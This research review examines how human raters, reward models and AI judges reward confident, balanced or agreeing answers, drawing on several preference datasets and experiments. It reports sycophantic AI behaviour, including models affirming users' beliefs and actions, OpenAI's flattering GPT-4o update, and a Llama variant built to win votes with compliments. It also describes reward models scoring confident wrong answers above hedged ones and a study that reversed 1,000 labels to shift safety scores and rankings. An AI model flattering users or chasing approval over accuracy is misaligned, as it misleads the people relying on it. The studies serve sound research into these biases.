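All the labellers favoured much the same traits, but not equally. The preference for longer answers had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's. The preference for structured formatting followed the same pattern. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and AI judges even more so, may rely on simpler rules of thumb. Confident wording was not among the five traits on which the labellers differed most, so the strength of that preference can't have varied by more than about 0.06 between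 them. On this evidence, replacing crowdworkers with experts would not remove the preference for confident answers.

### How raters can favour confidence but not opinions

PRISM's raters preferred more confident answers in one analysis and rejected definitive opinions in the other. Both results can be right, because an answer can be confident without giving an opinion.

Imagine that a user asks whether abortion is wrong, and that models give three kinds of reply. A refusal consists of an apology and a statement that the model can't comment. A verdict declares that abortion is wrong and that no reasonable person disagrees. An explanation sets out firmly what the law is and why people disagree. Suppose raters prefer the explanation to the refusal 70% of the time and to the verdict 60% of the time. The explanation sounds surer than the refusal but less sure than the verdict. If two thirds of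 the pairs contrast an explanation with a refusal and the rest contrast it with a verdict, the more confident reply wins

(2/3 × 70%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 60%

of the time. This is close to the 61% for PRISM, even though verdicts lose. The numbers are invented, but they show that the overall reward for confidence depends on what the confident answers were up against.

The real data fit this explanation reasonably well. The AI judge found that the two answers differed in avoidant tone in 30% of PRISM pairs and 11% of Chatbot Arena pairs. They differed in refusal in 16% of PRISM pairs and 7% of Chatbot Arena pairs. The less confident answer in a PRISM pair may therefore often have been the evasive one. Findeis and colleagues didn't publish how often the traits coincide in PRISM, so this is a guess. If it is correct, removing refusals from the dataset would shrink the apparent reward for confidence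 and might reverse it.

The two analyses also differ in ways unrelated to opinions. Movva and colleagues held length constant and removed factual prompts, while the strength measure does neither.

### Length, correctness and relevance

Longer answers won in all three datasets that Findeis and colleagues studied. On Chatbot Arena, the answers that their AI judge rated more confident also tended to be rated longer, better structured and more factually correct, so users may have picked confident answers for any of these reasons. Many Chatbot Arena prompts have right answers, so the +0.10 there is only weak evidence about taste or values. The judge could also have mistaken confidence for correctness, as the crowdworkers in Hosking's study apparently did.

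Holding length constant deals with only one of these problems. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had an effect of −34%. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event and was advised to rent or buy second-hand. Another asked for help building a first website and was advised to choose a host that uses renewable energy. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

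Opinions could lose for the same reason. Someone who asks how abortion laws differ between countries may find the model's own view as unwelcome as the tip about web hosting. The same person may welcome it after asking what the model thinks. An average over both kinds of prompt wouldn't reveal the difference. The method is especially weak here because it uses only the two answers, without the prompt. Adding the prompt barely improved the predictions on average, though it helped more in HH-RLHF.

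Whether raters agreed with the opinions could also explain why definitive opinions won 46% of the time in PRISM. For example, a definitive opinion on abortion would win 46% of the time if raters who shared it chose it 70% of the time and an equal number who disagreed with it chose it 22% of the time. All of these raters might like a confident opinion as long as it matched their own. Separating the effect of agreement from the effect of confidence requires experiments that control which side an answer takes.

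### Reversing a thousand labels

A small share of the labels can have a large effect on a reward model. Movva and colleagues showed this using Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of refusals. They found the pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of them. The two data releases they used contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

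They then trained one small reward model on the original labels and another on the altered ones, and tested both on RewardBench 2, a standard set of tests for reward models. In its safety questions, the model has to give the best of four answers the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%, much worse than guessing. The other, trained with 1,000 labels reversed, scored 46.2%, and its performance on other skills such as maths and following instructions wasn't measurably different.

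The same labels also affect model rankings. Chatbot Arena uses votes to calculate Elo ratings, a measure from chess in which a 112-point lead means winning about 66% of the time. After the swap, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Before the swap, a model that often refused harmful requests lost votes for refusing.

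The researchers didn't try this with hedges or opinions. Doing so would be harder to justify, because a developer can point to a safety policy when deciding that a refusal should have won, but has no equally obvious reason to overrule someone who preferred "*Vertigo* is the better film" to "it depends".

### Confidence in newer models

Findeis and colleagues also compared ten newer chat models with GPT-4o, giving every model the same 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A positive strength here means that a model showed a trait more often than GPT-4o did. Because an AI judge might favour models from its own family, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgements.

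| Model | Confident statements: Gemini as judge | Confident statements: Claude as judge | Admitted uncertainty: Gemini as judge | Admitted uncertainty: Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.12 | +0.44 | −0.02 | +0.03 |

Both judges rated Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as more confident than GPT-4o, but they disagreed about which of the two was more confident. They also disagreed about whether GPT-5.1-Chat was more or less confident than GPT-4o. Its answers were much shorter than GPT-4o's, and perhaps only one judge treated that brevity as bluntness. Claude Haiku also rated GPT-5.3-Chat as both more confident and more willing to admit uncertainty, so an increase in one doesn't require a decrease in the other.

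The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena in spring 2025 gives a rough idea of what a model built to win votes might look like. Compared with the version Meta released, it was more verbose in almost every pair (+0.97), more enthusiastic (+0.95) and more likely to compliment the user's question (+0.92), but it admitted uncertainty only slightly less (−0.03).

### Choices that raters never had

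Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions as PRISM, to start conversations about values, but generated the answers differently. PRISM sampled answers from 21 models with a lot of randomness, which produced pairs that differ in tone and in whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers to each prompt, with instructions to reflect diverse values. Those answers differ in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget travel, but are fairly uniform in style.

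Community Alignment has no feature for declining to give an opinion or for asserting one, and its raters may feel as strongly about both as PRISM's do. The near-zero effect of "it depends" also applies only to one model's phrasing. PRISM's weakness is that its answers often differ in several ways at once, so a refusal may also be shorter, vaguer and more likely to begin "As an AI". Raters favoured answers that avoided that phrase (+5%), so a model that declined more gracefully might have lost less often.

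None of the features that Movva and colleagues list contrasts an opinion stated as fact with the same opinion stated as a personal view. The datasets may contain such pairs, but too few for the program to treat them as a recurring difference. To learn which version raters prefer, a developer would have to generate both, with the same reasons in each, and ask raters to choose.

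## Balanced answers and agreeing answers on contested issues

When a rater picks "abortion is wrong" over a balanced answer, the label doesn't show whether the rater likes firm opinions or agrees that abortion is wrong. PRISM can't distinguish these explanations either, because its participants wrote their own prompts and so didn't all judge the same answers, and because the dataset doesn't record their views on the issues.

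To separate the two explanations, a researcher can ask people for their position before they see any answer, then randomly give each person an answer that takes their side, one that takes the opposite side, or a balanced one. People who like opinions as such should approve of one-sided answers even when they disagree with them, while people who like agreement should approve only of those that take their own side.

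### An experiment on twenty issues

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ran this experiment with 7,434 people in the United States. They chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and used a standard survey question to define two sides of each. On abortion, the sides were "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases". They also took ten questions about each issue from Reddit and edited them lightly. Some questions were neutral, and others were strongly charged toward one side.

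Five models each gave a default answer to all 200 questions, without special instructions. GPT 5.4 wrote three more answers to each question. Two each argued for one side, and the third was balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. That made eight answers per question, or 1,600 in all.

Each participant received four of the issues at random. For each issue, they stated their own position, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about it, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1, so one step on the scale is worth 0.25. They released the 208,152 ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

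The table gives average approval across the 20 issues. Its last column shows how often each kind of answer was best by the researchers' standard of neutrality, maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Share of issues where it reached maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
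| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Both sides scored an answer that argued their own case 0.27 higher than one that argued the opposite case, which is slightly more than one step on the scale. There is no sign that participants liked opinionated answers in general. If GPT had picked sides at random, its one-sided answers would have averaged about 0.61 with either group, well below the balanced answer's 0.68 and 0.69.

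The researchers didn't vary how firmly the answers were worded, so the experiment can't show whether a tentative one-sided answer would have done better or worse than a blunt one. Participants also rated each answer on its own. A rater who sees a balanced answer next to one that agrees with them might react more strongly to the difference.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues wanted a definition of neutrality that they could test by asking people. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are the approval scores that an answer gets from the two sides. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier for which the gap between the sides is smallest:

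y* = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

The averages in the table show why both parts of the definition matter. Liberals and conservatives rate Grok's default answers about equally low, with a gap of only 0.01, the same as for the balanced answer. But the balanced answer scores higher with both sides, so Grok's answers are not on the frontier. GPT's default answers are on the frontier, because only the answer that argues the liberal side scores higher with liberals, and it does worse with conservatives. But their gap of 0.12 is too large for maximum equal approval. The researchers also made this comparison separately for each of the 20 issues. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 and had maximum equal approval for 12.

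In theory the best answer is one that both sides rate equally, but the researchers could only compare the answers they had generated, so a better one may exist for any of the issues. They also tried measuring the gap between the two sides' scores as a ratio, and choosing the answer that scored highest with whichever side liked it less. Neither change made much difference to which answers they selected.

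Stray and colleagues take the idea from conflict mediation, where a neutral party is useful because both sides trust it. They think it is important that some widely used AI models are neutral, but they don't think every model should be. A model could pass a test for political slant by refusing to answer, but under their standard a refusal will fall below the frontier if both sides dislike it.

The balanced answer could have lost. One side might have distrusted AI more than the other, or thought that GPT chose weak arguments for that side's case. People with strong views also tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. The nearly equal scores suggest that none of these factors shifted approval much on average.

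### What balance costs

On average, users approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that agreed with them. Approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, a drop of about 8% in each group, or a quarter of one step on the scale. Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2%.

Balanced answers lost much more approval on a few issues. The one on abortion lost 26% of conservatives' approval, and the one on moving police funding to social services lost 14% of liberals' approval. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Balance therefore seems to reduce approval only slightly on most policy questions, but much more where people regard the opposing view as illegitimate.

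The participants' written comments fit this pattern. About 4% of balanced answers got a very low average rating across the seven statements, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. People who disliked a balanced answer complained more often than others about its clarity, or said it invented a second side. But some people wanted a verdict, including one who praised Grok's default answer on gun control for stating its position immediately, without sugar-coating.

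Approval was also lower when the Reddit question was politically or emotionally charged, especially for the default answers. Many people ask about politics in charged language, so tests with neutral survey questions may overstate how much people approve of a model's default answers.

### Conversations with an assistant that takes a side

Agreement can build up over several turns of a conversation. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The five topics were quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research and limits on hate speech. The researchers first measured each participant's opinion, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

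People rated the model as more competent, trustworthy, warm, persuasive and satisfying when it shared their opinion. Every assistant in the experiment took a side, so a general preference for opinionated assistants can't explain the difference. The effects were modest. When agreement between person and model rose by one standard deviation, ratings rose by 0.22 standard deviations for trust, 0.19 for competence and 0.16 for satisfaction. Sharing the model's personality did not raise ratings, and introverts rated the introverted model lower than extroverts did.

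Participants rated the agreeing model as more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. A developer who used ratings like these as rewards would favour the model that seemed more persuasive over the one that changed more minds.

Eder and colleagues didn't test a balanced assistant, so their results don't show whether people would have preferred one to an assistant on their own side. The comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) didn't include a balanced assistant either. Across three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics, participants preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to chatbots that challenged them, and saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

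Given that last result, telling raters to choose the less biased answer may not remove the effect, because they might follow the instruction sincerely and still pick the answer that agrees with them. The small drop in fairness ratings for balanced answers in PARETO is more encouraging, since it suggests that people can recognise a fair answer when it includes their own side, which a chatbot that only challenges them doesn't do.

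People like agreement about their own behaviour too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model about a personal conflict made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

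### Agreement in the labels

Participants in these experiments rated answers for researchers. The earliest detailed evidence that agreement also wins in labels used for training comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as being truthful, being empathetic or matching the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

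P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α measures how much raters cared about that feature. Fitting all the features together helps separate their effects. For example, if answers that agree with the user also tend to be assertive, the formula can estimate how much each trait matters when the other stays the same.

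Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' choices, though not always the best. Truthfulness also predicted their choices, and Sharma and colleagues' summary says that assertiveness did too. This evidence partly supports both explanations for the success of opinionated answers. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that differed from its rival only in agreeing with the user would have won at most about 56% of the time. The whole formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that the researchers had set aside, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

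HH-RLHF contains many factual and practical requests, so these results don't show what raters want on contested questions in particular. They also depend on GPT-4's judgement of what each user believed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, deal with some of these problems by asking whether agreement was appropriate, since a good answer should agree with a user who says something true. An AI grader first classified each claim in a prompt, for instance as valid, invalid or contested, then placed each answer on a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the grader's label matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

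The researchers then compared chosen and rejected answers in three datasets. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap, all claims | Gap, contested moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.7 |
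| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +3.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Among the other pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. Some of the largest gaps were for valid claims, where agreeing is correct.

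Contested moral claims fit that reassuring conclusion less well. Their gap in Chatbot Arena was +19.6, larger than the +14.2 for valid factual claims. Agreeing answers can't have won on contested claims by being accurate, because by definition neither side of such a claim is simply right. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader called invalid, the gap was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

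These gaps are raw comparisons, so a more agreeable answer may also have been longer, warmer or less likely to refuse. The analysis also doesn't show what the raters believed. It measures agreement with the person who wrote the prompt, which is the same as agreement with the rater only when the rater wrote the prompt and meant it. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, so an answer that supports the view in a prompt about a moral question usually agrees with the voter too.

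The same is true of people who use ChatGPT and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward based on these clicks was one of several changes in the update, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

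OpenAI's checks before the release were also open to the bias they needed to catch. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' positive signals. It later called this the wrong decision. The case shows how a product can do well on user preference while agreeing with people too much. However, OpenAI's account covers flattery, anger and impulsive decisions as well as opinions, and the company published no figures on political questions, so the case does not show how large the effect is on contested issues.

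### Who the raters are

When raters pick the answers they agree with, the effect on the labels depends on what the raters believe. Suppose a developer asks 100 people to compare two equally firm answers about school vouchers, one in favour and one against. Seventy of them support vouchers, 30 oppose them, and everyone picks the answer they agree with. The answer in favour wins 70% of the time, and a reward model that fits these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula will score it 0.85 higher. If the pool had been split 50–50, each answer would have won half the time and the gap would have been zero. The reward model therefore learns to favour one side only when the pool is lopsided, even though individual raters choose in the same way in both pools.

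Now suppose the developer adds a balanced answer, which everyone ranks below their own side's answer and above the other side's. In the lopsided pool, the answer in favour beats the balanced one 70% of the time and the answer against beats it 30% of the time. What a researcher sees then depends on which opinions the models happened to express:

| Opinionated answers that favour vouchers | Opinionated answers beat the balanced one, 70–30 pool | Opinionated answers beat the balanced one, 50–50 pool |
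|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 34% | 50% |

These imaginary raters care only about agreement. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the 66% alone that they like strong opinions, or from the 34% alone that they dislike them.

The example also shows that a developer who records only which answer won loses information about how strongly each rater preferred it. In a hypothetical pool that is 70% liberal, with the real approval scores from PARETO, the answer arguing the liberal side would average 0.67 and the balanced answer 0.69. The one-sided answer would score higher only if more than about 78% of the pool were liberal, because opponents dislike it much more than supporters prefer it. But if each rater picked the answer that scored higher with their own side, the one-sided answer would win 70% of the labels, because each supporter's mild preference would count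 as much as each opponent's strong dislike.

Checking whether raters agree with each other doesn't help. Filtering out disagreement as NVIDIA did, with three raters for each pair, would raise the voucher answer's share of wins from 70% to 93%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related point that when working conditions push many raters in the same direction, their labels agree, so a filter for agreement leaves the bias in place.

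A representative pool would not solve the problem either. If 70% of the public supports vouchers, a representative pool will also reward the answer that favours them. Someone who thinks a model should share the majority's opinions might accept that, but it conflicts with rules that require models to stay neutral on contested questions. Maximum equal approval avoids this by giving each side the same weight regardless of its size. To use it, a developer has to know which side each rater is on, and Stray and colleagues had to collect a new dataset partly because PRISM lacked that information.

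Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how people label also matters, since a Chatbot Arena voter may pick the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment rater may think more explicitly about values. Community Alignment's raters also came from five countries, which could have made a difference. But Stray and colleagues note that Community Alignment has no political prompts, so its small gaps might partly reflect milder subjects. Because the datasets differ in raters, prompts, answers and instructions, comparing them can't show which of these reduced the reward for agreement.

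Most default answers in PARETO were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and the gap was largest for GPT's answers. Liberal-leaning raters could produce this pattern, and so could the models' initial training text or the companies' own rules. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) observes that earlier work had linked sycophancy to labels that favour agreement without fully tracing how those labels change a model's behaviour. The source of the liberal lean is at least as unclear, because companies don't publish their raters' political views.

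### What people say they want

People who reward agreement may still say they want balance. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI chose prompts whose ideal answer people might reasonably disagree about, and generated three of the four answers to represent different views of how to respond.

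Participants' rankings matched those of an AI model applying OpenAI's Model Spec about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on the parts of the document about expressing uncertainty and staying objective, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% match may not show that participants supported the rules, because the AI model had learned from human preference data and might have predicted people's choices without applying the Model Spec faithfully.

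A later release, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail about the reasons by including the criteria that participants used. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each person rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a model should avoid this) to +10 (a model should do this). They could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

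One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants gave a negative average rating to the criterion that the model should take "a clear, one‑sided stance" instead of giving a purely balanced summary. They gave positive ratings to presenting arguments for and against so that users could reach their own conclusion, and to staying neutral unless there was overwhelming evidence either way. The researchers also made a shorter list of the most highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other, which includes thorough pros and cons.

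This is direct evidence that some people don't want a model to pick a side, but it comes from only one prompt. The published example shows only whether each average was positive or negative, so a narrow majority against a one-sided stance would look the same as near-unanimity. Only the person who wrote in a criterion rated it, so a plus sign next to one may represent a single person. The question is also partly factual, so someone could ask for both sides because economists are uncertain about the effects of a basic income, and still welcome an opinion on whether it would be fair.

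On other prompts, participants wanted the model to take a moral position. In one, an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The criteria with positive ratings include stating a clear moral objection to the discrimination and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone, and a model could do both by objecting calmly.

The criteria for answering a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" are harder to reconcile. According to the short list, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people around the world would regard that affirmation as an opinion. People who share it may see it as part of a neutral answer, much as people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. Hitzig and colleagues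 warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among their participants, who all chose to take part and had to be able to read English.

The criteria predict people's choices only moderately well. In a follow-up with 982 people, some of them new to the project, participants chose the answer that better satisfied the criteria in slightly more than 60% of comparisons. People could therefore ask for balance and still often choose an answer for another reason, such as agreeing with it. But PARETO suggests that wanting balance and preferring agreement conflict less than they seem to. If people like a balanced answer almost as much as one that takes their side, they can sincerely ask for balance and still rate the agreeing answer slightly higher.

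### When the evidence is lopsided

Balance can mislead people when one side is much better supported than the other. If a user asks whether climate change is happening, an answer with one paragraph for each side implies that the evidence is evenly matched. Stray and colleagues accept that approval isn't the same as truth. They limited their issues to policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out purely factual disputes.

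Disagreements about values are not always easy to separate from disagreements about facts. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax may disagree about whether it is fair, but also about whether it would reduce emissions. A balanced answer could present a well-supported estimate and a baseless one as equally reasonable. Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies involve values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust.

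They also expect their standard to encourage accuracy. People tend to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer that contained one should lose their approval. They cite research in which people's political motives helped crowd-sourced fact-checking. But they leave the effect on accuracy as a question for future work, and the standard could instead reduce accuracy. Suppose one side holds a false belief about a policy. An answer that corrects the belief gets an approval of 0.50 from that side and 0.80 from the other, while an answer that omits the correction gets 0.65 from both. If these are the only answers available, both are on the Pareto frontier, and maximum equal approval selects the one without the correction.

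Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives reason to doubt how well people detect misleading arguments. They showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to a user who had stated a misconception. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed convincingly. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. They could not use the internet. They were also judging answers to someone else's misconception, so they had no personal reason to want the agreeing answer. Someone defending their own political side might examine an opponent's argument more closely than these crowdworkers did, and their own side's argument less closely.

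Stray and colleagues suggest that a balanced answer should include a position when enough people hold it, rather than when it is plausible in the abstract. If an answer has room for four positions, for example, any sufficiently like-minded quarter of the population would be represented. This rule stops a developer from excluding views it dislikes, but it would also admit popular false beliefs. The researchers accept this, with exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence, because they think people excluded from a debate may turn against democracy.

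A model can avoid much of the difficulty by separating a question's factual parts from its value judgments. On a carbon tax, it could say that carbon emissions warm the climate, give the best estimates of the tax's effects and how uncertain they are, and present both sides only on whether the costs are fair. This fits the CoVal criterion about staying neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming. But raters need to know how strong the evidence is to apply that criterion, and those who don't know may reward a balanced answer even when one side has almost no support.

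## How reward models and AI judges score hedged answers

Reward models and AI judges score far more answers than raters do, so a scorer that learns a pattern from a few labels can apply it to every answer it scores.

A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called a hidden state. In the simplest design, its final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. If adding "I'm not sure" shifts the hidden state in much the same way whatever the subject, and that shift lowers the score, the hedged answer loses about the same number of points whether the question is about capital cities, abortion or the film *Vertigo*.

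Even a small penalty for hedging can strongly affect which answers are selected. If plain answers beat hedged ones 55% of the time, the gap in Bradley–Terry scores is only 0.20, but a program that keeps the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal answers will keep the plain one every time.

The penalty can also be larger than the labels justify, as it apparently was in the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested on capital cities. One possible reason is that hedged answers to factual questions are more often wrong. A reward model that can't check the facts may treat hedging as a sign of error, and then do the same on questions of taste, where there are no errors to detect.

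### Direct wrong answers beat hedged ones

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured this penalty in five reward models. Four were recent and close to the best available, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

The researchers first set out how an unbiased reward model that is capable of a task should score four answers:

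r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A hedged answer is one that states uncertainty. If the question is about the capital of Australia, a plain "Canberra" should rank first, followed by a hedged "Canberra", a hedged "Sydney", and a plain "Sydney". OpenAI's Model Spec ranks these four outcomes in the same order.

The researchers added uncertainty by changing "The answer is Canberra" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". They did this with answers from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, reasoning and academic subjects. The table shows the results before and after their correction. The figures for wrong answers are simple averages over the four benchmarks, and an ideal reward model would score 100% on them.

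| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | After correction | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
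| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |

All five models usually scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong answer. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the PlausibleQA trivia questions, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time.

Hedging also made the models worse at picking out correct answers. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, chose the hedged correct answer to school maths questions only 26.5% of the time. DeBERTa had the smallest penalty, but it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones even without hedges.

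The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked them incorrectly.

All these results come from a single hedge, which expresses doubt about the speaker's own judgement. Reward models might respond differently to "There's a 70% chance that", as people did in Gaertig and Simmons's studies. The hedge also contains "I think", which people use to mark an opinion as their own, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that phrase from the effect of the doubt. If part of the penalty comes from the phrase, a reward model would also give a lower score to "I think *Vertigo* is better", however firmly the rest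 of the answer made the case.

### Subtracting the hedge

The correction changes the hidden state just before the reward model calculates the score. Fein and colleagues took several hundred questions from each benchmark and gave the reward model a hedged and a plain version of the same answer to each. They averaged the hidden states of the hedged versions, subtracted the average for the plain versions, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. For any new answer with hidden state h, they then calculated

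h_new = h − (p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the hidden state points in the hedging direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. The final layer then scores what is left. The method needs no retraining or new preference labels.

The correction removed almost all of the accuracy loss. However, hedged wrong answers still beat direct wrong ones only 46–70% of the time, which is closer to chance than to the ideal of always. The corrected models did distinguish, to some extent, when a hedge was appropriate. On MMLU, the corrected Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct answer higher 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the original answers correctly, and 33.7% when it hadn't. Its hidden states apparently contained useful information about its reliability, which the penalty had been masking.

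The correction didn't make the models noticeably worse at other tasks. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after. The correction changed which of two answers a model scored higher in 257 cases on that benchmark. GPT-5.1, rating the answers blind, scored the newly favoured ones as more uncertain, at 3.29 on a ten-point scale compared with 2.40. The direction was found using one stock sentence, but it therefore also slightly affected ordinary answers with other wording.

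Subtracting a direction can also remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the end of each answer and checked whether the label that a reward model scored highest correlated with its accuracy. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Applying the correction at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

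The same approach failed for agreement with the user. When users suggested a wrong answer to a question that the five reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. A developer might therefore fix the penalty for hedging and still have a reward model that favours answers matching the user's politics.

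### Preferences from before the labels

An AI judge can penalise hedging in the preference data it labels because of its earlier training. It first learned from text in which people who hedge often know less than people who don't, and its developer has usually then trained it on other preference labels. When asked to choose the more accurate or helpful answer, it may treat a hedge as a sign of ignorance. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has traced a judge's penalty for hedging to its source.

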